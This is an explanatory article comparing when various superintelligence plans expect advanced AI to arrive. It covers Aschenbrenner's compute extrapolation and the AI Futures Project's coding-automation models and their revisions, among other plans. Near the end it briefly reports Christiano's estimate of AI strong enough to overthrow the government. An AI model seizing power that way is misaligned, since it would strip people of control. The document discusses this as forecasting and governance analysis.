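# Timeline beliefs in published plans for the transition to superintelligence

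## What are timelines, and which plans are compared?

A timeline is a belief about when AI will reach some stated level of capability. "Human-level AI by 2030" is a timeline, and so is "not this century". Since 2024, several researchers, campaign groups and AI companies have published plans for how the world should handle AI that surpasses people. Each plan gives or implies an arrival date, meaning the year or span of years in which its authors think such AI could arrive. The date matters because laws, treaties and new agencies take years to set up, and a planner who expects superhuman AI in two years has to leave out anything that takes five. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years the US Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a whole country of geniuses.

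### AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that far exceeds humans in only one field, as chess programs do, is neither. Authors define these terms differently, and Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" for systems that match or exceed Nobel laureates in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Two plans that name the same year may therefore refer to different kinds of systems.

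AI research is cognitive work, so AI that is good at it can help produce better AI, which then helps more. People call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), and call it "full" once it no longer needs human work. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group, measures the loop with a "progress multiplier". A company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The group estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter. With a multiplier of 100, research that would have taken people ten years takes about 36 days, and the AIs then face the same diminishing returns that people would have faced after those ten years.

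Takeoff is the period from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a short takeoff, in which hundreds of millions of AGIs would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Beliefs about takeoff are separate from beliefs about timelines. Someone can think that AGI is thirty years away and that superintelligence will follow within months, or that AGI is nearly here but superintelligence will take years longer. The second view is more comfortable for a government because officials would have years to watch what the systems do and respond.

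### Medians and ranges

Careful forecasters spread their belief over many years. Suppose one of them, writing at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 12% in 2030 and 8% in 2031. Those figures add up to 50%, so the median, the date before which half the probability lies, is the end of 2031. The forecaster spreads another 40% thinly over the years from 2032 to 2050 and keeps the last 10% for "later or never". The middle 80% of the probability runs from partway through 2028 to the end of 2050. The most likely single year, the mode, is 2029, two years before the median. The mode often falls before the median in AI forecasts, because AGI's arrival could be delayed by decades but cannot come before the forecast is made.

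The gap between mode and median has already caused confusion. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to its scenario, AI 2027, explaining that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland, one of the authors, recalled that the scenario's overall timeline had been close to the lead author's median when the group started writing. Reading the title as the year by which the authors thought AGI was 50% likely is an understandable mistake.

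### Forecasts, targets and conditional forecasts

A forecast is what someone expects to happen, and it is wrong if that doesn't happen. For example, Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that superintelligence would exist by the end of the decade.

A target is what someone is trying to bring about. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Companies put years on goals like this partly to attract investors and to set a pace for their own staff. A missed target may only show that the work went slowly. Targets are still some evidence about what insiders think possible, though weaker evidence than forecasts from the same people would be.

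A conditional forecast is what someone expects if a stated condition holds, though newspaper summaries tend to leave out the condition. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws (the regular gains in capability from more computing power) continue "for only a year or two longer". To turn that into an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate the probability of the condition. Someone who gives the scaling laws an 80% chance of lasting that long, and reads "likely" as 75%, gets 60%, plus the chance that the scaling laws stop holding sooner and powerful AI arrives anyway.

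One document can contain all of these. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a second scenario by most of the same people, forecasts that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. It also gives a conditional date, with superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing to stop the race. The year in the title is a target, the date to which the group would like the world to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project announced the scenario as a recommendation and said it was not a prediction. The target is also flexible. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if the trustworthy AIs of 2040 ask for until 2100 to be sure of their safety work, people should agree. The group did not push its expectations back by thirteen years between the two scenarios, even though their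 titles are thirteen years apart.

### Dates on the page and dates between the lines

Some authors state their date outright, and scenario writers have little choice because they have to say what happens in which year. Thomas Larsen (2026) observed in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, that most rival proposals are more abstract and can fit many possible futures. A more abstract proposal can omit the year, so readers have to infer it from deadlines and from words like "now" and "immediately".

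MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance calls smarter-than-human AI "imminent" without giving a year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a California nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades.

A call to act "now" is weaker evidence of a short timeline than it seems, because when to start also depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. Suppose an inspection system for data centers takes four years to build. A government that expects superintelligence in five years has to start within a year, while one that expects it in fifteen can wait eleven. But a government that can't tell which forecast is right should also start at once, and so should one that expects the work to take twelve years. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both give reasons for acting soon that don't require a confident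 early date. MIRI argues that there is a strong case for beginning because the infrastructure for stopping AI development could take years to build, and the AI Futures Project wants its proposal in force soon because its authors are uncertain how much time remains.

### The plans

Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team working on control of superhuman AI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations but warned that it relies on a good deal of speculation. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to guard their secrets against China, and he wants democratic states to reach superintelligence first. He thinks no startup can handle this and expects the US government to take it on.

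Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a complete answer to the risk that AI causes human extinction. They ask countries to immediately adopt measures that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, then set up international institutions that keep those measures from collapsing, and only then develop advanced AI on a sound scientific basis.

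*Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) is a book-length essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Aguirre argues that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence for now and should instead develop powerful AI tools that people can control. His main proposed policy is a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI system.

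Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through an accelerating race with China to one of two endings. The AI Futures Project states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", so it is not strictly a plan. The comparison includes it because it is the forecast behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan the group released in July 2026. In that plan, the United States and China agree to place nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect, to open AI research to public view, and to raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step.

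MIRI calls for a halt, meaning an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. Its researchers compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, they found only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, which is to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to shut down AI development, and then probably use it for a long time. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, followed in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs, track chips to check compliance and restrict dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications available.

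Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a series of statements rather than a single plan, and their advice has changed over time. Anthropic makes most of its case in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) mapped the risks in January. By June he was writing that the measures Anthropic had favored until then, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were not enough. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without stopping them. The latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent full RSI. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

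OpenAI's statements range more widely. They include *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) and a twelve-page policy paper on the economy. The policy paper proposes trials of a four-day week and a public wealth fund that pays citizens a share of the gains from AI, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026 and signed by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

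### Adapting to a date or moving it

A planner can take the arrival date as given and prepare for it, or treat it as something policy can change. Aschenbrenner mostly prepares. He expects superintelligence this decade and argues that security, safety research and the government project must be ready when it arrives. OpenAI's wealth fund is also a preparation, since it would help people live with superintelligence but would not delay it. MIRI, Miotti, Aguirre and Kokotajlo's group want to change the date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A would stretch development that might otherwise take one year over perhaps a decade.

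This affects how to interpret a forecast date that passes without superintelligence. If nobody has slowed development by the end of 2030, people who expected superintelligence by then were wrong. But if it hasn't arrived because Washington and Beijing signed a deal in 2029, that doesn't show that the 2030 date in the AI Futures Project's scenario was wrong, because the scenario described a world with no deal. Dates from authors who want a delay usually depend on the same condition, whether or not it is stated.

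A plan can also include both preparation and delay. Amodei wants capabilities to advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to catch up, and expects that even then "progress will still seem fast".

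## Why did Situational Awareness expect superintelligence this decade?

Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence this decade by extending past trends in AI training, which pointed to AGI by about 2027, and then estimating how quickly AGIs could improve AI if they did the research themselves.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of "effective compute". One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is about a factor of three. Effective compute combines the computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training method. If researchers get the same performance from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has gone up by one OOM, even without more hardware.

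Physical compute for the leading models had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies kept spending more. Algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate. The best evidence for that came from ImageNet, an image-recognition test with public results going back to 2012. The research group Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, though with wider error bars.

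The two rates add up to one OOM a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the four years to the end of 2027 would bring four OOMs, a 10,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, at five OOMs, or 100,000-fold. The starting date probably explains most of the difference. His forecast of computing clusters, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, starts from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. At 0.5 OOMs a year, the 5.3 years from then to the end of 2027 would bring about 2.7 OOMs of physical compute. Adding two OOMs from algorithms brings the total to 4.7.

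| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Trend per year | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 0.5 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 0.5 | 1–3 (best guess 2) |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 1 | 3–6 (best guess 5) |

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He argued that another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and other experts. This is the least rigorous part of the argument, because the sum estimates how much effective compute will grow but not how much AGI needs. Only the comparison with children connects the two, and Aschenbrenner called it "highly imperfect".

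Aschenbrenner left a third source of progress, "unhobbling", out of the sum because it was hard to measure. Unhobbling means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it reason step by step or giving it tools. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that a GPT-4 base model's score on its tasks rose from 5% to 20% with the training GPT-4 had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training and tools. Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains from longer thinking. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. He equated millions of tokens with months. With changes like these, he expected AI by 2027 that could work alone on a project for weeks.

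Situational Awareness defined AGI as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and warned that the error bars were large. It gave no median and said that people could reasonably disagree about one, but that the most likely single year should fall later this decade.

### From AGI to superintelligence

The next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts by estimating how many AI researchers companies could run. Aschenbrenner expected AI chips equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia's older A100s by 2027. In 2024 a dollar paid for an hour on one A100 or for about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so the whole fleet could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that would match almost 200 million people. Keeping half the chips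 for experiments would leave enough for about 100 million.

A few hundred people at a leading company were enough to sustain 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of algorithmic progress a year. Aschenbrenner thought that about a million times more research effort would speed this up at least tenfold, giving five OOMs in a year. That would be a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AGI.

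He also described a slower path, in which the last tenth of a researcher's job is hard to automate. AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, then by more than three times in 2027 or 2028. The tenfold speed-up and superintelligence both come in 2028 or 2029.

### This decade or much later

Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on AGI arriving in a single decade. He changed his mind when he decided that forecasters should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute AGI needs, rather than how many years it will take. *Situational Awareness* projects more than ten OOMs for the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law at its best.

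Situational Awareness expected progress to become several times slower after the early 2030s because much of it comes from one-time gains. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to building a trillion-dollar cluster, but after that their spending can't grow much faster than the economy, at around 2% a year. Chip designers can adapt general-purpose chips to AI only once. Algorithmic progress is harder to predict, but it should also slow once most of the best scientists work on AI and the research workforce can't keep multiplying.

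In an example with invented probabilities, a forecaster at the end of 2023 gives each of the next sixteen OOMs a 5% chance of bringing AGI, and keeps 20% for "more than sixteen or never". At Aschenbrenner's rate of five OOMs in four years, or 1.25 a year, growth covers ten OOMs by the end of 2031. Those ten OOMs hold 50% of the probability, so the median is 2031. Growth then slows to 0.25 OOMs a year. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, half of the remaining probability lies in the next five OOMs, which now take twenty years. The median moves from 2031 to 2051, and the chance of AGI in the coming year falls from about 11% to 2.5%.

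So if AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, anyone who accepts the argument can't keep saying it is three years away and would have to move their date back by decades. The exception is a delayed scale-up, because the argument is based on OOMs, and its dates assume the scale-up happens on time. If power shortages or a treaty kept clusters small, the early 2030s could pass with several OOMs still to come, and AGI might arrive soon after growth resumed.

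### How the recommendations depend on the dates

In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to tighten security immediately and gave two deadlines, both of which would be later if AGI arrived later. Companies were already inventing the methods that AGI would need, and he predicted in June 2024 that the key ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The finished model, a file that a thief can copy, would become worth stealing only near AGI, but protecting it from a determined state would take new hardware, redesigned data centers and probably many years of preparation. He expected AGI in three or four years, so he concluded that this work had to start at once. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI company, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale from 0 to 4. War on the Rocks later made the same point about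 lead times, arguing that secure data centers take years to build while AI advances in months.

In *Situational Awareness*' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence would follow by 2030. He thought the project might be a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, without formal nationalization. Although he was mainly making a prediction, he also favored an early start because officials would need a couple of years to secure the labs and merge them into a working organization. He thought ordinary regulation might be suitable if AI developed more slowly, but would not work in a year when the situation changed every week.

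The argument for keeping a lead over China depends more on a short takeoff than on AGI in 2027. Aschenbrenner wrote in the China chapter of *Situational Awareness* that with a two-year lead, the United States and its allies could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure their systems were safe and still finish first, but with a two-month lead they would have no time to spare. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because, if being a few months ahead is decisive, each side has too much to gain from secretly breaking the deal. If takeoff lasted ten years, a few months would matter much less, whether AGI came in 2027 or 2045, and his case against a treaty would be weaker. Anthropic has since written that evasion of chip export controls and the copying of American models have let China follow closely. The company thinks prompt action could still secure a lead of 12 to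 24 months by 2028.

### Objections to the extrapolation

Kannegieter (2024), an early critic of the forecast, wrote in an August Lawfare article that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that developers were running out of text, one of the most concrete objections to his forecast. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web, holds only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text again helps, but the benefit fades to nothing after about sixteen passes. He saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall. But he expected models to learn to practice, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did when it played millions of games of Go against itself after studying human ones. That expectation relied on research that companies were keeping secret,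 and it has held up so far, since models have kept improving.

A model can also pass exams and still be bad at a job. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a bright new employee five minutes after arriving, who hasn't read any of the company's documents. Unhobbling was meant to fix this, and his argument required it to work for only one occupation, AI research, which people do entirely on computers. The objection still came up in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), which discussed a comment from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress that Patel, a podcaster, describes. Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

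The tenfold research speed-up is harder to defend. Automated researchers would need chips for their experiments, and a hundred million of them would have no more chips than the humans they replaced. Aschenbrenner thought this shortage was probably the most important bottleneck. He argued that AIs would choose better experiments and get them right the first time, and colleagues at AI companies told him that this alone could reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to progress at the frontier, perhaps because they don't have enough chips. Aschenbrenner answered that most academics had been working on other problems and didn't know what researchers at the companies knew.

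New ideas also get harder to find. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, and he concluded that automated research could keep accelerating. But on his own trend, training compute also grew a hundredfold in those years. If the extra compute produced much of the algorithmic improvement, adding researchers without adding compute will achieve less than he estimated.

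Specialists still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, but Aschenbrenner's schedule is no longer at the early edge of expert opinion. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who works on AI alignment, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

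### How the predictions have turned out

Most of the predictions in *Situational Awareness* that can be checked by December 2026 have been largely accurate. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), listed four that had come true: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defense budget, Chinese spies target AI companies, traditional software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks.

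Aschenbrenner expected world AI investment to roughly double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, which implies around $300 billion for 2025. S&P Global (2026) put the AI infrastructure market at $337 billion in 2025. For 2030, however, S&P Global forecasts $1.2 trillion, while Aschenbrenner expected about $8 trillion. S&P Global counts only vendors' revenue, but that difference in definition can't explain much of the gap, because the two figures for 2025 were so close.

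The cluster forecast shows a similar pattern. *Situational Awareness* predicted that the largest training cluster would use about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in June 2026 and expected an Amazon site that serves Anthropic to pass 1 gigawatt in October. For January 2028, though, the largest site it lists is Meta's Hyperion, at only 1.7 gigawatts. Companies can train a model across several sites, and newer chips do more computation per watt, so the shortfall in compute may be smaller than the shortfall in power. If the scale-up is running late, Aschenbrenner's window for AGI extends further into the 2030s.

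*Situational Awareness* expected a government AGI project by 2028, but there is little sign of one yet. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) described AI development as mostly private, with minimal oversight, and private companies still lead it at the end of 2026.

Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund also called Situational Awareness, has become bolder. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a 167-page letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, he argued that AI has begun to accelerate its own development and that 2027 could bring roughly three years' worth of progress. That pace would match the slower path in his 2024 essay, in which superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2029. He also predicts that 2027 will be the last year in which modern life feels "a little normal", a remark ponder quotes from *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner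 Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* His fund gives him a financial interest in being believed. It lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Those profits are better evidence for his spending forecasts than for his superintelligence forecast, since data-center suppliers can do well without superintelligence.

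## How did AI 2027 reach its dates, and how have they moved?

Aschenbrenner could connect effective compute with ability only through a comparison with schoolchildren. By the time AI 2027 came out ten months later, METR had begun to measure the length of coding tasks AI can finish, so AI 2027 could extend that trend instead. It estimated when AI would take over all the coding at a leading company, then how quickly such AIs would improve AI. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarized the result as complete automation of coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion late that year.

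### From coding tasks to a superhuman coder

METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the AI must succeed more often.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* is about the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company does, but much faster and cheaper. Under the full definition, an SC has to be as productive as the company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

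The forecasters used two methods. In time-horizon extension, they picked the horizon an SC would need and counted the doublings left to reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs can do one-hour tasks, an SC needs a horizon of one working month (167 hours), and the horizon doubles every four months. Getting there takes 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months. If growth is super-exponential, each doubling is quicker than the last. If each takes 10% less time, the total falls to about 22 months. In the real forecast, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this method gave September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for super-exponential growth, with every other setting at its median.

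The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The forecasters estimated when AIs would reach a top score, then added time for the abilities they would still lack for work in a real company. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives an example of such a gap. Even on a narrow job like optimizing one piece of code, a team of AI agents has to work out which approach to try first and which agent does what.

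The benchmarks-and-gaps model gave Lifland a median of 2028 and Nikola Jurkovic, who also worked on the forecast, a median of 2027. Lifland didn't fully trust the models, so he moved his overall median to 2030 to allow for problems they left out.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that an SC arrives in March 2027 and splits the rest of the path to superintelligence into milestones. It estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then divides that time by the progress multiplier. Because the multiplier rises as the AIs improve, a harder step can take less time than an easier one. A step that would take people four years takes just under five months at a multiplier of 10, while one that would take them twenty years takes less than two and a half months at a multiplier of 100.

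In the model behind this forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took three months, the second would take 2.1 months and the third about 1.5, and all the doublings together would fit into ten months, no matter how many there were. In practice, the limits of intelligence would eventually stop the doublings. The forecast reached superintelligence within months even though it assumed no increase in training compute.

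Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the group began the project in the summer of 2024, but had slipped to 2028 by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept 2027, his most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events have about a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

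### Objections to the model

The super-exponential curve drew the most criticism. The blogger titotal, who went through the model's code in a long review in June 2025, objected that the curve makes the date hardly depend on how capable AIs are at the start. In the invented example above, if AIs began with a horizon of one minute instead of one hour, exponential growth would need almost two more years to reach a working month. The super-exponential curve would need only eight or nine more months, and it would pass every finite horizon within 40 months wherever it started. Titotal also found little support for the curve in METR's data.

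The defense of the super-exponential curve is that AIs will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, so at some point the horizon has to go to infinity, which an exponential curve never does. That's a good reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast needed both. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried a pure exponential with his other settings unchanged, and full coding automation moved back five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, it came in 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out super-exponential growth as a conservative assumption and still arrives at a date in the early 2030s. Without the super-exponential curve, then, the forecast moves back by several years but not by decades.

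FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the original timelines forecast, accepted the benchmarks-and-gaps method but got a much later date. Its median for the SC was January 2032, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow the companies down. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, one of its forecasters wrote that the scenario had felt farfetched at the time but that many of its details now seemed "scarily close" to reality. But he moved his date by only a year, from 2032 to 2031. He still expected the same obstacles, though he had begun to doubt that they would slow development as much.

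### December 2025 to April 2026: later, then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two old models with one. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. An AC is similar to an SC but somewhat weaker.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the SC in December 2031, between 3.25 and 5 years later than the old time-horizon method, depending on which of the old curves it is compared with. Two of the five years came from reducing how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automatic. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, so if AIs doubled the pace of research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated the help from AIs partway to the milestone. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff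 added about a year, counting the chips that experiments need added about another, and new estimates for other settings added the last. Slower progress than expected on METR's 80% horizon accounted for only 0.6 of a year, so most of the revision came from correcting the model rather than from any slowdown in AI.

The predicted takeoff also became slower. In the new model's median case, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last if only the AIs' judgment about which experiments to run improves. A three-month doubling is followed by doublings of 3.6 and 4.3 months, and the explosion continues only with more chips or better coding. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings still get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model.

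The authors' medians moved less than the model's output. Lifland had distrusted the old model, so his median moved only from 2030 to 2032. Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Press reports treated the revision as a retreat from a confident prediction. In January 2026, the group clarified that it had never been sure of 2027 and could not confidently name any year.

Three months later the dates moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's AC median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After new models continued the fast trend in time horizons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about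 half a year at four months each. A third of his revision could therefore come from one judgment about how capable an AC has to be, which METR's measurements can't settle.

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model of research automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
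| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and revenue |

In the first row, Lifland's date is for the SC and Kokotajlo's is for the intelligence explosion. The last three rows give dates for the AC.

### August 2026: extrapolating the coding speed-up

By August the group trusted time horizons less, because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an AC, and people who disagreed about the super-exponential curve got very different dates from the same data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

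The simple version of the method assumes that AI's contribution grows exponentially. This contribution is uplift minus one, because engineers without AI work at 1x. Kokotajlo's median estimate of current uplift was 2x, a contribution of 1. He put the AC at 20x, a contribution of 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings to reach. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

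The doubling time is harder to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x the following April. The contribution (uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in about seven months, or one every two months. The model in the April survey was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

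Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate its contribution by the same factor, the doubling time isn't affected, but the starting point is. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though it thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The simple model gives these dates for an AC, with a milestone of 20x:

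| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The milestone itself matters less, since using the 32x figure from the group's full model would delay the central date by only three and a half months. But an AC may not correspond to any uplift figure. A reader of the August update objected that a speed-up multiplies the work of human coders, so it produces nothing when there are none, and the group therefore needed evidence that AIs can work without people. The full model deals with this by assuming that AIs will eventually be able to do every coding task. That may well be right, but the uplift data can't confirm it.

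The group's third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same AC date, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the methods are less independent than they seem, because the same people chose the settings for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they could have steered toward their existing views without noticing.

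The three authors' forecasts also differed more than the three methods' results did. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, earlier than in the simple model because the full model lets AI shorten the doubling time as it takes over more of the work. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland named several model settings that he and Kokotajlo had chosen differently, but guessed that their biggest difference outside the model was a "pure vibes-level" one about how quickly coding agents were improving.

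### Grading the scenario

A detailed scenario also lets its authors check how quickly real events are following it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

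The group converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's duration by that pace. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches automated coding 1.75 years later, at the beginning of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 2.33 years, which puts automated coding in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This assumes that the relative pace stays the same, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

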